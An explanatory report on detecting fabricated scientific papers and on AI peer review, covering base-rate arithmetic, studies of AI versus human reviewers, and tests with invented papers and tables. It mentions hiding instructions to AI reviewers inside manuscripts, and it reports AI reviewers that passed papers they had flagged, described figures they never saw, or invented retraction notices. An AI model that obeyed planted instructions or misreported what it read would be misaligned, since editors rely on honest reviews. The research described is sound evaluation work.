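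A clearer difference was that fraudulent papers used fewer adjectives. Markowitz suggests that people describing an experiment that never happened have fewer details to draw on. If so, their writing is vague because they lack material, not because they are trying to hide something. Software that detects this vagueness might then have trouble with text from a language model, which can produce as many plausible details as needed.

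Guessing would classify half the papers correctly. A model using the five features classified 60.7% correctly, one using over 100 categories of words 71.6%, and one using individual words and two-word phrases 75.6%. Markowitz warns that this is not accurate enough to identify fraud in new papers. The odds of a fraudulent paper coming with open data were a little over a third of those for a genuine paper.

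Software can also consider the authors' reputation. In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict whether a biomedical paper would be retracted. The model reads the title and abstract, along with ratings of the authors, their institutions and the journal. Its average F1 score was 76.2 out of 100, compared with 66.9 for the best alternative.

Without the ratings, however, the score fell to 66.5, so the model's advantage came from information about prestige, which would have made the Surgisphere papers look safe. In 46% of cases, a test for bias found signs that a low-ranked journal counted against the paper. Having copies of the model argue for and against each paper reduced the total number of bias cases by about 30% but lowered the F1 score to 73.5.

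Pub-Guard-LLM explains its predictions in plain English, which editors might find useful. Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues trained it on explanations from a larger model, which they told to make "a firm case" for why each retracted paper had issues and should be retracted. A system trained on such examples can write a convincing case against a sound paper, so editors have reason to be cautious about its explanations.

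It also predicts retraction rather than fraud, and journals retract papers for honest errors too. Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues say nobody should use it to accuse researchers of misconduct or to reject manuscripts automatically.

### Why a small error rate can produce mostly false alarms

An editor who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is that the paper is fabricated. This is the precision of the check, and it depends on the base rate as well as on the check itself. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, then

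precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a publisher screens 10,000 papers and a plausible 2% are fabricated, which makes 200 fabricated papers and 9,800 genuine ones. GIJN reports that Adam Day, whose company Clear Skies makes software to spot fake papers, estimated that paper mills produced up to 2% of all papers published in 2022, and about 3% of those in biology and medicine. A check with a sensitivity of 80% would flag 160 of the 200 fabricated papers and miss 40.

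If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 98 genuine papers. That makes 258 flags, of which 160 are correct, so the precision is 62%. If the false positive rate is 10%, it flags 980 genuine papers, and the precision falls to 14%. The table also gives results for a higher base rate and for the error rates of Markowitz's most accurate model.

| Base rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Fabricated papers flagged | Genuine papers flagged | Precision |
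|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 1% | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 2% | 80% | 10% | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 10% | 80% | 1% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 2% | 77% (Markowitz) | 26% (Markowitz) | 155 | 2,558 | 6% |

Making the check more sensitive would hardly help. Even if the check with the 10% false positive rate caught all 200 fabricated papers, its precision would rise only from 14% to 17%, because it would still flag 10% of the genuine papers, which far outnumber the fabricated ones. A developer who wants editors to trust the flags should reduce false positives first.

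Test results can hide this problem, because researchers usually include far more fakes than a journal would receive. Half of the papers in Markowitz's study and in Scancar's tests were fraudulent, and between 22% and 39% of the papers in Pub-Guard-LLM's test sets were retracted. Precision measured on such a collection will be much higher than in an ordinary journal. Sensitivity and false positive rates carry over better if the journal's papers are similar to those tested.

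### False accusations and staged checking

A false alarm can delay the author for months while the journal investigates, and a rumour of fraud can outlast the investigation. It is also hard for the author to refute. Someone whose reference doesn't seem to exist can send a copy of the work, but no document proves that an abstract resembles a paper mill's output only by chance.

These harms probably fall mainly on certain groups. A model that associates fraud with Chinese institutions or obscure journals will make most of its false accusations against researchers who work or publish there, and who often have less standing to defend themselves. Editors who see the flags may then become more suspicious of the next paper from the same country, even if the software doesn't flag it.

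Publishers can limit the harm by checking in stages. They first run an inexpensive screen on every paper, then request data or original images for the flagged ones, and investigate only if the files are missing or look wrong. Suppose the publisher above uses the screen with the 10% false positive rate, which flags 1,140 papers, and an expert examines the data for each one. If the expert recognises 80% of the fabricated papers and wrongly suspects 1% of the genuine ones, 128 fabricated papers and about 10 genuine ones remain. Precision rises from 14% to 93%, and the publisher has 138 cases to investigate instead of 1,140.

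This works because the screen raises the base rate for the expert from 2% to 14%. It also depends on the expert having new evidence. If the expert only reread the abstract, the phrases that misled the software might also mislead the expert, and precision would rise much less.

However, each stage misses some fabricated papers. In this example, 40 get past the screen and another 32 get past the expert, so the publisher catches 64% of them instead of the 80% that the screen alone would flag. A poor screen, such as Carlisle's baseline test, would miss far more. It therefore makes sense to flag papers on weak evidence at first and demand strong evidence later. The publisher could also request data from a random sample of papers that the screen didn't flag. It could then estimate how many fabricated papers the screen misses, and a request for data would no longer imply suspicion.

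Some publishers already work roughly like this. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends an article back to its authors if some references are questionable, and usually rejects it if more than a small proportion are. Scancar and colleagues report that three journals at another large publisher use the cancer model on new submissions. Editors there combine it with other tools and never reject a paper because of the model alone. They don't tell authors when the model flags a paper, so that paper mills can't learn to evade it. That is understandable, but it means an honest author has no chance to correct a mistake until somebody raises a concern.

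## Are AI reviews now better than human reviews, and do they find more errors?

Unlike screening software, which looks for one sign of fabrication at a time, an AI reviewer reads the whole manuscript and comments on whatever seems wrong, as a human reviewer does. Until recently, researchers who compared AI and human reviewers mostly concluded that AI should assist human reviewers, not replace them. In October 2026, two researchers at Harvard reported that AI reviews were better than human reviews by every measure they could construct.

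### Claude against paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, a working paper by King and Worthington (2026), uses 124 manuscripts from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews (ten manuscripts had two). The manuscripts and reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on a paper before its authors send it to a journal. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who don't see the authors' names. The reviewers read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. The study therefore compared Claude's reviews with much better ones than a journal usually gets from busy volunteers.

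Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions: with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and with instructions written for an AI and access to web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared Claude's review with the human one, both overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, communication and sources. GPT-5.5 saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

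Claude's review won in 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed, so the human reviewers won none. One figure in the paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134, as EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out, but the conclusion is the same either way. Claude's review also ranked higher in at least 87% of pairs in each of the seven areas, according to King and Worthington.

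AI models may be biased towards AI writing, so King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and, separately, compared only reviews of similar length. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that Claude kept its advantage both times. Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs of reviews each, without knowing that an AI had written one review in each pair, and picked Claude's in 26 of 30 judgements.

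The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge whether a review sounded helpful but not whether it was right. To measure accuracy, King and Worthington checked individual claims in the reviews against the manuscripts, counting a claim as incorrect if the manuscript contained evidence against it. Human claims were judged incorrect in 152 of 956 assessments (16%), compared with 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) for claims by Claude without tools. Claude also cited no invented sources.

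*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several criticisms of the study. Nearly all the manuscripts were quantitative. By Erz's account, a language model produced the dimensions on which it later judged the reviews, and nobody measured how well these matched what people would choose. The editors may also not have been experts in the papers' topics. These criticisms are reasonable, but to overturn the result they would have to account for a very large margin, and Erz thinks language models are excellent at reviewing papers.

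A bigger limitation is that rapidPeer asks reviewers to help authors improve a draft, and tells them not to focus on whether it is good enough for a particular journal. King and Worthington did not measure whether the authors' revisions improved the papers, or whether Claude's reviews would help an editor decide what to publish. They have a good case that a strong model now gives social scientists better feedback than a well-paid expert does, but they did not test whether the model would notice that a paper's data didn't exist.

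### Journals and a conference

Two comparisons at medical journals earlier in 2026 had conflicting results. In one, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared human reviews with ChatGPT's for 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points. Rajakumar and colleagues concluded that AI could screen for basic errors but lacked insight and critical judgement.

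*AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that editors rated AI reviews higher than human reviews on average. The study used 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, 20 accepted and 20 rejected, along with their 77 original human reviews. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini wrote another 41 reviews. Two investigators rewrote all 118 in the same format to hide which were by AI, and two editors scored them on seven criteria. The AI reviews scored higher on five, including precision and balance, and averaged 13.2 points out of 14, compared with 11.4 for the human reviews.

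The AI reviews were no better than the human reviews at predicting the editor's decision, however. The AI recommendation matched the decision for 67.5% of manuscripts, and the human reviewers' majority recommendation matched it for 71.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The human reviewers had an advantage, because the editor presumably read their reviews before deciding. The editor's decision is also a doubtful standard, because all 20 rejected manuscripts later appeared in print, so either other editors evidently disagreed or the authors fixed the problems.

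*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, which took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. The organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers in the main track. Their system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work. It then combined its findings into one review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The AI reviews contained no scores and did not replace any human reviewer.

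Authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversaw them returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review. They rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The biggest gap, on a scale from −2 to 2, was 0.67 points for identifying technical errors. But respondents thought the AI reviews dwelt more on minor issues and contained somewhat more technical errors of their own, the reverse of what King and Worthington found. The model in the Harvard study was newer, which may explain part of the difference. Respondents also gave their impressions, whereas King and Worthington checked claims one by one.

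This survey was not blind, and participation was voluntary. Authors were more enthusiastic about the AI reviews than reviewers were. Authors may have resented the AI reviews less than the human ones, since only the human reviews came with a score that could lead to rejection.

The reviewers' answers are more informative about what AI adds. About 47% of reviewers and senior committee members agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

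### Tests with known errors

A review's rating doesn't show which errors the review missed, so researchers need papers with known errors to measure that. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a test called SPOT from 83 recent papers containing 91 errors. The papers' authors had acknowledged every error, and each was serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The model receives the full text and images and must list every error with its location. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn from a preprint archive, and counted how often a model's list of up to five problems included the error that the papers' authors had named.

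The other two tests used planted errors. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, added 90 mistakes to copies of five of their own papers. Biswas and colleagues used a language model to insert 783 flaws into papers from the previous year's AAAI conference, then ran their review system on the altered papers.

| Test | Known errors | Model or system | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
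| Son and colleagues | 91 real errors in 83 papers | o3 (April 2025) | 21% |
| Zhang and Abernethy | the authors' stated error in 245 withdrawn papers | o3 (April 2025) | 48% to 51% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted mistakes | checker built on GPT-5 | 60% |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 planted flaws | AAAI-26 review system | 64% |

The table doesn't show steady progress, because the tests differ so much. o3 found 21% of the errors in SPOT and about half of those in the withdrawn papers, most of which were in mathematics and physics, fields that suited it. In SPOT, it found 63% of the faulty equations and proofs when it had four attempts, but none of the duplicated figures.

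The best score of any model on SPOT in May 2025 was o3's 21%, and the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found only 10% of the errors. o3 is now several generations old, though people still quote such figures as evidence that AI can't check papers. Results also depend on how people use a model. In the AAAI-26 tests, a single prompt asking for a review caught 43% of the planted flaws, while the full five-stage system caught 64%. The full system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on exaggerated or misplaced claims of significance (45%).

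In the planted-flaw trials at medical journals, human reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the serious flaws. This compares only loosely with the AAAI-26 results, because the papers and flaws were different and human reviewers weren't given the AAAI-26 papers to check. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a machine-learning conference that comes closer to a direct comparison. Only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, while GPT-4, a much older model, could identify certain flaws of this kind.

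### Mistakes in published AI papers

Bianchi and colleagues then ran their checker on 2,500 published papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. One copy of GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, faulty proofs and tables that didn't match the text. A second copy examined each suspected mistake and discarded false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices can't fully account for this rise, since the average also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages.

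To check these flags, the team randomly selected 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake. They divided the papers among themselves, examined all 316 flags, and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The team had also built the checker, so they may have been generous, but objective mistakes leave less room for this than judgements of quality would. They considered about a third of the confirmed mistakes potentially serious. Most of the rest were small, such as a typo in a formula.

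This precision is far above o3's 6.1% on SPOT, but Son and colleagues counted every flag as false unless it matched an error on their list. They thought models were very unlikely to be finding real errors that the list had missed. If papers in general contain several mistakes each, as the GPT-5 results suggest for AI research, some of those "false" flags were probably correct.

Finding one of the confirmed mistakes required knowledge from outside the paper. Its authors described a dataset of 30 million pairs and claimed to have used the first 15 million, but the real dataset has about 0.3 million. GPT-5 had no search tool, so it must have learned the true size in training. An AI reviewer could catch some fabricators this way if they misdescribe something public. It could not use this method to check a claim about eighty patients at a hospital that has published nothing about them.

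Researchers have since moved from models that read a paper once to agents that work through a problem in many steps. In August 2026, Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* reported that such agents were proving good at finding errors in decades-old papers and reference databases. These errors had survived both peer review and decades of use.

Nearly every paper contains a mistake, so an error is poor evidence of fabrication. Errors with no plausible innocent cause, such as the scattered impossible averages that GRIM can expose, are stronger evidence, but a general list of mistakes doesn't separate them from honest mistakes.

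### Reviewers who find the same things

Journals ask several people to review a paper partly because each will notice something different. Suppose each reviewer finds half of a paper's flaws. Two who work independently will together find 75% on average. But if the second reviewer thinks much like the first, they might find 70% of the flaws the first found and only 30% of the ones the first missed. Each still finds half, but together they find only 65%. If reviewers always notice the same flaws, adding more reviewers leaves the total at 50%.

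Running the same model several times helps less than asking several independent reviewers would. In SPOT, o3 found 18% of the errors in a single run (counted slightly differently from the 21% above) and 38% across four runs. If the four runs had been independent and every error equally hard to find, they would have found 56%.

Human and AI reviewers seem to complement each other. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared reviews by four Claude agents with student reviews of 72 final data-analysis projects from a graduate course, and found that the agents and students mostly identified different problems. Experienced reviewers might have overlapped more with the agents. The agents were good at finding implementation mistakes and invalid statistical methods, whereas the students were better at interpreting the results and suggesting how to improve the model. A conference that adds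 an AI review to its human ones, as AAAI-26 did, should therefore catch more problems than one that adds another similar human review.

It loses this benefit if the human reviewers are already using AI. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured whether reviewers of the same paper had started to repeat each other. GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, listed the problems each review raised and grouped those that matched. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. If one reviewer raises seven problems, another raises nine, and they share one, the overlap is one in seven, or 14%.

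Average overlap rose from 12.0% at ICLR 2026 to 21.3% at ICLR 2027. The practical loss so far is smaller than this increase suggests. Three reviews of a paper together raised 19.0 different problems on average, down from 19.9, and the third review added 5.46 new ones, down from 6.12.

Gusev also ran a detector of AI-generated text on the reviews. Two flagged reviews of the same ICLR paper overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews did. Similar wording could make two reviews look as if they raised the same problem, but when Luna rewrote old human reviews in its own style, their overlap rose by less than one point. So the reviews seem to have become more alike in substance.

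AI use is probably part of the cause, but Gusev's data can't establish how much. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, and some of those reviewers may have used AI without being detected. The detector also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that an AI had only polished. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models listed and matched the problems, and people checked only the listing. Repeating the analysis on a sample with three other models gave a rise of at least 7.9 points each time.

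Zancanaro and colleagues found that AI reviewers agreed with human reviewers on whether to publish more often than human reviewers agreed with each other. They treat this agreement as a strength. It is useful for making consistent decisions, but an editor trying to find a hidden problem would rather have one reviewer who disagrees with the others for a good reason.

### A randomised experiment at ICML

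Kim and colleagues tested how letting reviewers use AI affects a conference's reviews. They randomly assigned some papers and reviewers at ICML 2026, which received more than 24,000 papers, to one of two policies. One banned language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

The choice of policy hardly affected the outcome. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the senior researchers overseeing the reviews rated these 0.08 points higher on a five-point range.

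The experiment measured the effect of the rules, which many reviewers broke. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. Since 91.5% of the permissive group used AI, the two groups still differed a lot, but less than the organisers intended. The result suggests that using AI as a reading and writing aid has little effect on which papers are accepted. It doesn't show what would happen if AI did the judging, or whether reviewers with equal scores had become more alike in their criticisms.

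None of these people could enforce the rules by reading the reviews, either. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that detectors often mistake human-written reviews polished with AI for AI-written ones. At a conference of this size, that would lead to hundreds of wrongful accusations.

### Why finding errors is not the same as detecting fabrication

A reviewer that writes better reviews and finds more errors will probably also catch more careless fabrication. Most human readers missed the 39 discrepancies in the stem-cell paper because comparing every number with every other is tedious, and tedium doesn't stop an AI reviewer from doing it.

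A reviewer can find a contradiction only if the paper includes both of the conflicting details. If an author invents patient data and then calculates the results from it correctly, an AI reviewer will find no contradiction, and neither will GRIM or statcheck.

The tests of error finding exclude this problem by design. Son and colleagues removed images copied between papers, and errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code. Zhang and Abernethy removed cases in which the raw data were unreliable or the code had a bug. These exclusions were sensible, since it would be unfair to penalise a model for missing something it could not have seen, but they mean that a model could score 100% on either test and still be unable to recognise invented data.

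King and Worthington's check of incorrect claims would penalise a reviewer who detected fabrication. If a reviewer wrote that the patients in the nausea trial did not exist, the manuscript would contain evidence against the claim, including a table of the patients' ages. This wouldn't matter for genuine papers, but it makes the check a poor measure of how well reviewers detect fabrication.

An AI reviewer might advise the inventor of that trial to report confidence intervals, explain how the hospital concealed which patients got the drug, and correct an average that doesn't match its group size. Following this excellent advice would make the paper more convincing. King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official AI prompt and require authors to submit the resulting review with their paper. This would help honest authors, but a fabricator could also run the prompt repeatedly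 and fix each inconsistency before an editor saw the manuscript. In Turner's description of the scheme, the editor would also get a second AI review from a secret prompt, but by then the paper might have no contradictions left.

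## Do AI reviewers notice when a paper is invented?

The error-finding tests excluded invented data by design. A few researchers have since given AI reviewers papers about studies that never took place, but only one team seems to have shown the same papers to human reviewers.

### Made-up abstracts at a conference

That comparison took place at a 2023 conference on judgement and decision-making in Vienna. For *Evaluating science*, Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues (2024) had an early version of ChatGPT write 20 abstracts about studies that nobody had done. They added these to 305 real abstracts whose authors had agreed to take part. The analysis covered 245 abstracts, including all 20 fakes. The reviewers were 217 researchers who had submitted abstracts to the conference. Each agreed to review one AI-generated abstract along with the usual three, without knowing which it was. They rated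 the quality of the research and the likelihood that AI had written the abstract on scales from 0 to 10. GPT-4 answered the same questions.

| | Human reviewers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How much more likely they thought it that AI had written the made-up abstracts | 4.15 points | 0.28 points |
| How much lower they rated the quality of the made-up research | 2.79 points | 0.12 points |

The study reports these average differences, not the share of abstracts each side classified correctly. Neither of GPT-4's differences was statistically significant, so in effect it rated the invented studies as highly as the real ones. GPT-4o did no better in a repeat of the test. GPTZero, an AI-text detector, separated the two groups by 8.3 points, twice as much as the humans did.

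It helped the human reviewers to know that one of their four abstracts was fake. They may also have rated an abstract lower just because they suspected that AI had written it. People have done much worse in other tests. In *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard*, eight spine specialists who review for journals correctly told AI abstracts from human ones 53.8% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. In the more recent *Confidence without consensus?*, clinicians recognised 49.3% of AI-generated urology abstracts, and only 40% of those by Claude. For the Vienna abstracts, ChatGPT was given little more than a subfield, which may have made the abstracts unusually generic and easy for experts to spot.

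GPT-4's failure no longer reflects what leading models can do. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked 72 models whether a person or an AI had written a text. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94%. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts as AI-written. If somebody repeated the Vienna experiment today, a leading model would probably beat the human reviewers at recognising the AI abstracts.

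### Who wrote it, and whether it happened

That would still not show that the model can detect fabrication. In the Vienna test, an AI wrote every made-up study and people wrote every real one, so a model could tell them apart by recognizing AI writing. Most later tests have the same design.

| | The study took place | Nobody did the study |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it up | the genuine items in most tests | seldom tested |
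| An AI wrote it up | seldom tested | the fakes in most tests |

A reviewer that could only recognise AI prose would get a perfect score on such a test. At a journal, it would accuse honest researchers who had used a chatbot to write up their results, and clear anyone who invented data but wrote the paper without AI, as Fujii presumably did in the years before chatbots.

Desai and colleagues also asked the models who had come up with a text's ideas, which is a little closer to asking whether a study was invented. Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas correctly 99% of the time when an AI had written up a person's ideas, and 89% of the time when an AI had supplied both the ideas and the prose. That could help an editor tell a real study with AI-polished prose from one that a chatbot invented. But knowing who thought of a study doesn't establish whether its data are real, because people can invent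 data for their own studies and an AI research system can run its own experiment and report it accurately.

### Papers with no experiments behind them

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested complete papers in *BadScientist*. They adapted an AI research system so that it no longer ran experiments. Given a topic in AI research, GPT-5 made up results, turned them into tables and figures, and wrote a paper around them. It used five writing tactics, separately and all together, which mostly made the invented work look more impressive or rigorous.

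Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed each paper and gave it an overall score, and Jiang and colleagues averaged the three scores. They first ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to decide what counted as acceptance. A pass mark of 7 brought the AI reviewers' acceptance rate closest to the conference's rate of about 32%. They also used a lower pass mark of 6.667. Real papers that reached it had at least an even chance of acceptance by the conference.

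| Share of invented papers accepted | Pass mark of 7 | Pass mark of 6.667 |
|---|---|---|
| Least successful tactic | 32% | 49% |
| Most successful tactic | 67% | 82% |
| All five tactics together | 52% | 69% |

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that the 82% acceptance rate comes from AI reviewers, not an actual conference. Comparing invented papers with real ones at the stricter pass mark is more informative. The AI reviewers would accept roughly a third of real ICLR submissions at that mark. They accepted at least that share of the invented papers whichever tactic GPT-5 used, and usually more.

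One possible reason is that AI reviewers' scores often have little to do with the quality of a paper. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open models review 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. When given only the text, both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. A reviewer that gives almost every paper a 7 would probably give an invented one a similar score if it looked like a paper.

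The same models found 12.1% of 145 contradictions that Alharbi had planted, and 22.2% when instructed to cross-check the numbers and figures. In half of the text-only reviews, the models described figures they had never received. Both models are much weaker than the current best models, and neither was in Jiang's test.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) looked at real reviews of ICLR 2026 papers that had each received at least two human and two AI-written reviews. Average human scores predicted the final decision somewhat better than average AI scores did, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.75. This gap is much smaller than Alharbi's results would suggest, so AI reviewers' scores are not always as uninformative as those two models' scores were.

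### Doubts that did not lower the score

In Jiang's test, at least one of the three reviewers raised a concern about the integrity of the work for 31% to 52% of the invented papers, depending on the tactic. Nearly all of these concerns came from o3. GPT-5 read the reviewers' comments and recorded whether each one raised such a concern.

But the AI reviewers often gave passing scores to papers they had flagged for integrity concerns. o3 did so in 26% to 52% of cases, and o4-mini in 50% to 100%. The o4-mini percentages are based on only a handful of papers, because it flagged fewer than one in ten.

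This is the most important finding in *BadScientist*, and the reviewers' scoring guide probably explains it. The guide covers things like methodology, significance and clarity, so a suspicion that the results are invented counts as one weakness among several, and a clear paper on an important topic can make up for it. A sensible editor would treat the suspicion differently, because clear writing doesn't matter if the results don't exist. A conference that sorted its papers by average AI score would not see these suspicions at all.

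Jiang and colleagues tried to fix this by adding an integrity check to the review. Each model had to label the paper as supported or at risk of fabrication, and quote its evidence. They tested this on 50 of the invented papers and 50 real ICLR submissions. The share of papers that drew an integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. The extra warnings didn't make the reviewers stricter, although more fakes didn't necessarily get through, since half of the papers were real.

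They also tried dropping the review and asking only whether the paper contained fabricated or unsupported material.

| | Invented papers flagged | Real papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| o3, review plus integrity check | 81.6% | 44.9% |
| o3, integrity check only | 98% | 84% |
| o4-mini, review plus integrity check | 0% | 8% |
| o4-mini, integrity check only | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1, review plus integrity check | 0% | 0% |
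| GPT-4.1, integrity check only | 24% | 12% |

Only o3 was clearly better than guessing at telling invented papers from real ones, and only when it also wrote a review. GPT-4.1 flagged no papers under the same instructions, and o4-mini flagged real papers more often than invented ones.

Even o3's best result would be little use to a journal. Suppose again that a publisher screens 10,000 papers, of which 2% are fabricated. o3 would flag about 163 of the 200 fabricated papers and about 4,400 of the genuine ones. Its precision would be 3.6%, compared with 2% for picking papers at random.

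Jiang and colleagues recommend that a conference accept a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag, so that a reviewer's doubts count even when its scores are high. This is a good rule for a check with few false alarms, but o3 flags almost half of all genuine submissions. Senior reviewers would have to re-examine all of these, and would soon start overriding flags without checking the papers carefully.

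Some features of the experiment probably made the AI reviewers perform worse than they could have. All three models date from April 2025, read each paper only once, and could not search the literature, run code or ask for data. Other features helped them. GPT-5 never saw a review, so it could not revise papers until they passed. The real papers came from human researchers, so o3 may have caught some of the fakes by their style. A fabricator could also hide instructions to the AI reviewer in the manuscript, and Ananya (2026) reports other problems with such tools in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

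The experiment also had no human reviewers. The three AI models accepted many of the invented papers, but we don't know whether people would have accepted fewer. Human reviewers rarely noticed the planted flaws in the medical trials, so they may not have done much better here.

### Invented tables of results

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) built a detector that looks for invented tables and ignores the prose. They collected 1,215 recent human-written papers on natural language processing and had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 write 1,173 papers on similar topics with made-up results.

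The detector relies on the idea that a language model can easily imitate the layout of a results table, but has more trouble with the numbers. It splits each table into its words (the title, headings and row labels) and its digits. A small language model then reads each part, and the detector calculates its perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. If the model gave every symbol a one-in-ten chance of coming next, the perplexity would be 10. The main warning sign is the difference between the two:

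mismatch = perplexity of the digits − perplexity of the words

In an invented table, the words tend to be conventional while the digits are odd for a table of that kind, so the mismatch is large. Huang and colleagues added simpler measurements of the numbers and of the table's shape. Compared with genuine tables, invented ones repeated values more often, had columns that rose or fell more steadily, and used fewer decimal places. The differences between neighbouring numbers were also less consistent than in genuine tables, which often report improvements over an earlier method.

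The detector was trained on papers by GPT-4o. It caught 93.3% of the other invented papers by that model, while wrongly flagging about 5% of human papers. At the same false positive rate, it caught only 21.8% of papers by GPT-5.2, which had not been in its training data. If 2% of all papers were invented, the share of flagged papers that were actually invented would fall from 26% with GPT-4o to under 8% with GPT-5.2.

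Huang and colleagues' comparisons suggest one reason for the drop. With a simple classifier and only the perplexity measurements, the detector had an AUC of 0.884 on GPT-4o's papers and 0.855 on GPT-5.2's. Adding all the other measurements raised the AUC to 0.986 on GPT-4o's papers but lowered it to 0.825 on GPT-5.2's, so with that classifier the extra measurements seem to have captured GPT-4o's habits. The more complex classifier that produced the catch rates above made better use of the extra measurements, but its AUC was still much lower on GPT-5.2's papers (0.883) than on GPT-4o's (0.987).

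The test doesn't show whether the detector recognises false results or only machine-made tables, because it again compares AI fakes with human originals. There is some reason to hope that it recognises false results. If a researcher asks a chatbot to put genuine measurements into a table, the digits still come from the experiment, so their pattern should look genuine. A detector that concentrates on digits is therefore less likely than one that analyses prose to flag an honest researcher who used AI for the writing. However, Huang and colleagues didn't test genuine data that AI had put into tables, or tables that a person had made up. They describe the tool as a way to choose papers for manual review, not as proof of misconduct.

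They also gave 50 tables, half of them invented, to three doctoral students in computer science. The students had an AUC of 0.66, a little better than chance. Three students are too few to tell us much about people in general. The students also saw each table on its own, whereas the detector combined all the tables in a paper.

### Papers that journals have already retracted

An AI reviewer might also recognise a false study because somebody else has already exposed it. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested this with 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention in the news and on social media. Journals had retracted or withdrawn most of them, and the others had corrections, formal warnings or public criticism. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assessed the quality of each paper 30 times from its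 title and abstract.

None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The model gave 190 of the papers average scores at or near the levels for "internationally excellent" or "world leading" research. Thelwall and colleagues then asked the model whether 61 claims from retracted papers were true. Its answers were positive about two-thirds of the time, including for at least one claim that researchers had refuted more than a decade earlier.

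This is weaker evidence about fabrication than it may seem, because journals also retract papers for plagiarism, ethical violations and honest mistakes, and an abstract seldom shows signs of any of these problems. The model had also not been asked about retractions, so in a follow-up, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) put the question directly to three open models. He used 161 of the same papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models answered that the paper had not been retracted.

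When the models did recognise a retraction, they often gave the wrong reasons for it. They rarely claimed a retraction falsely (55 times among some 34,000 articles), but those claims often came with a detailed retraction notice in which only the article's title was real. Thelwall also asked the models whether the articles contained clear errors in their methods. Gemma 3 answered yes for at least 97% of the articles in each of eight journals, so its answers were useless for telling bad papers from good ones.

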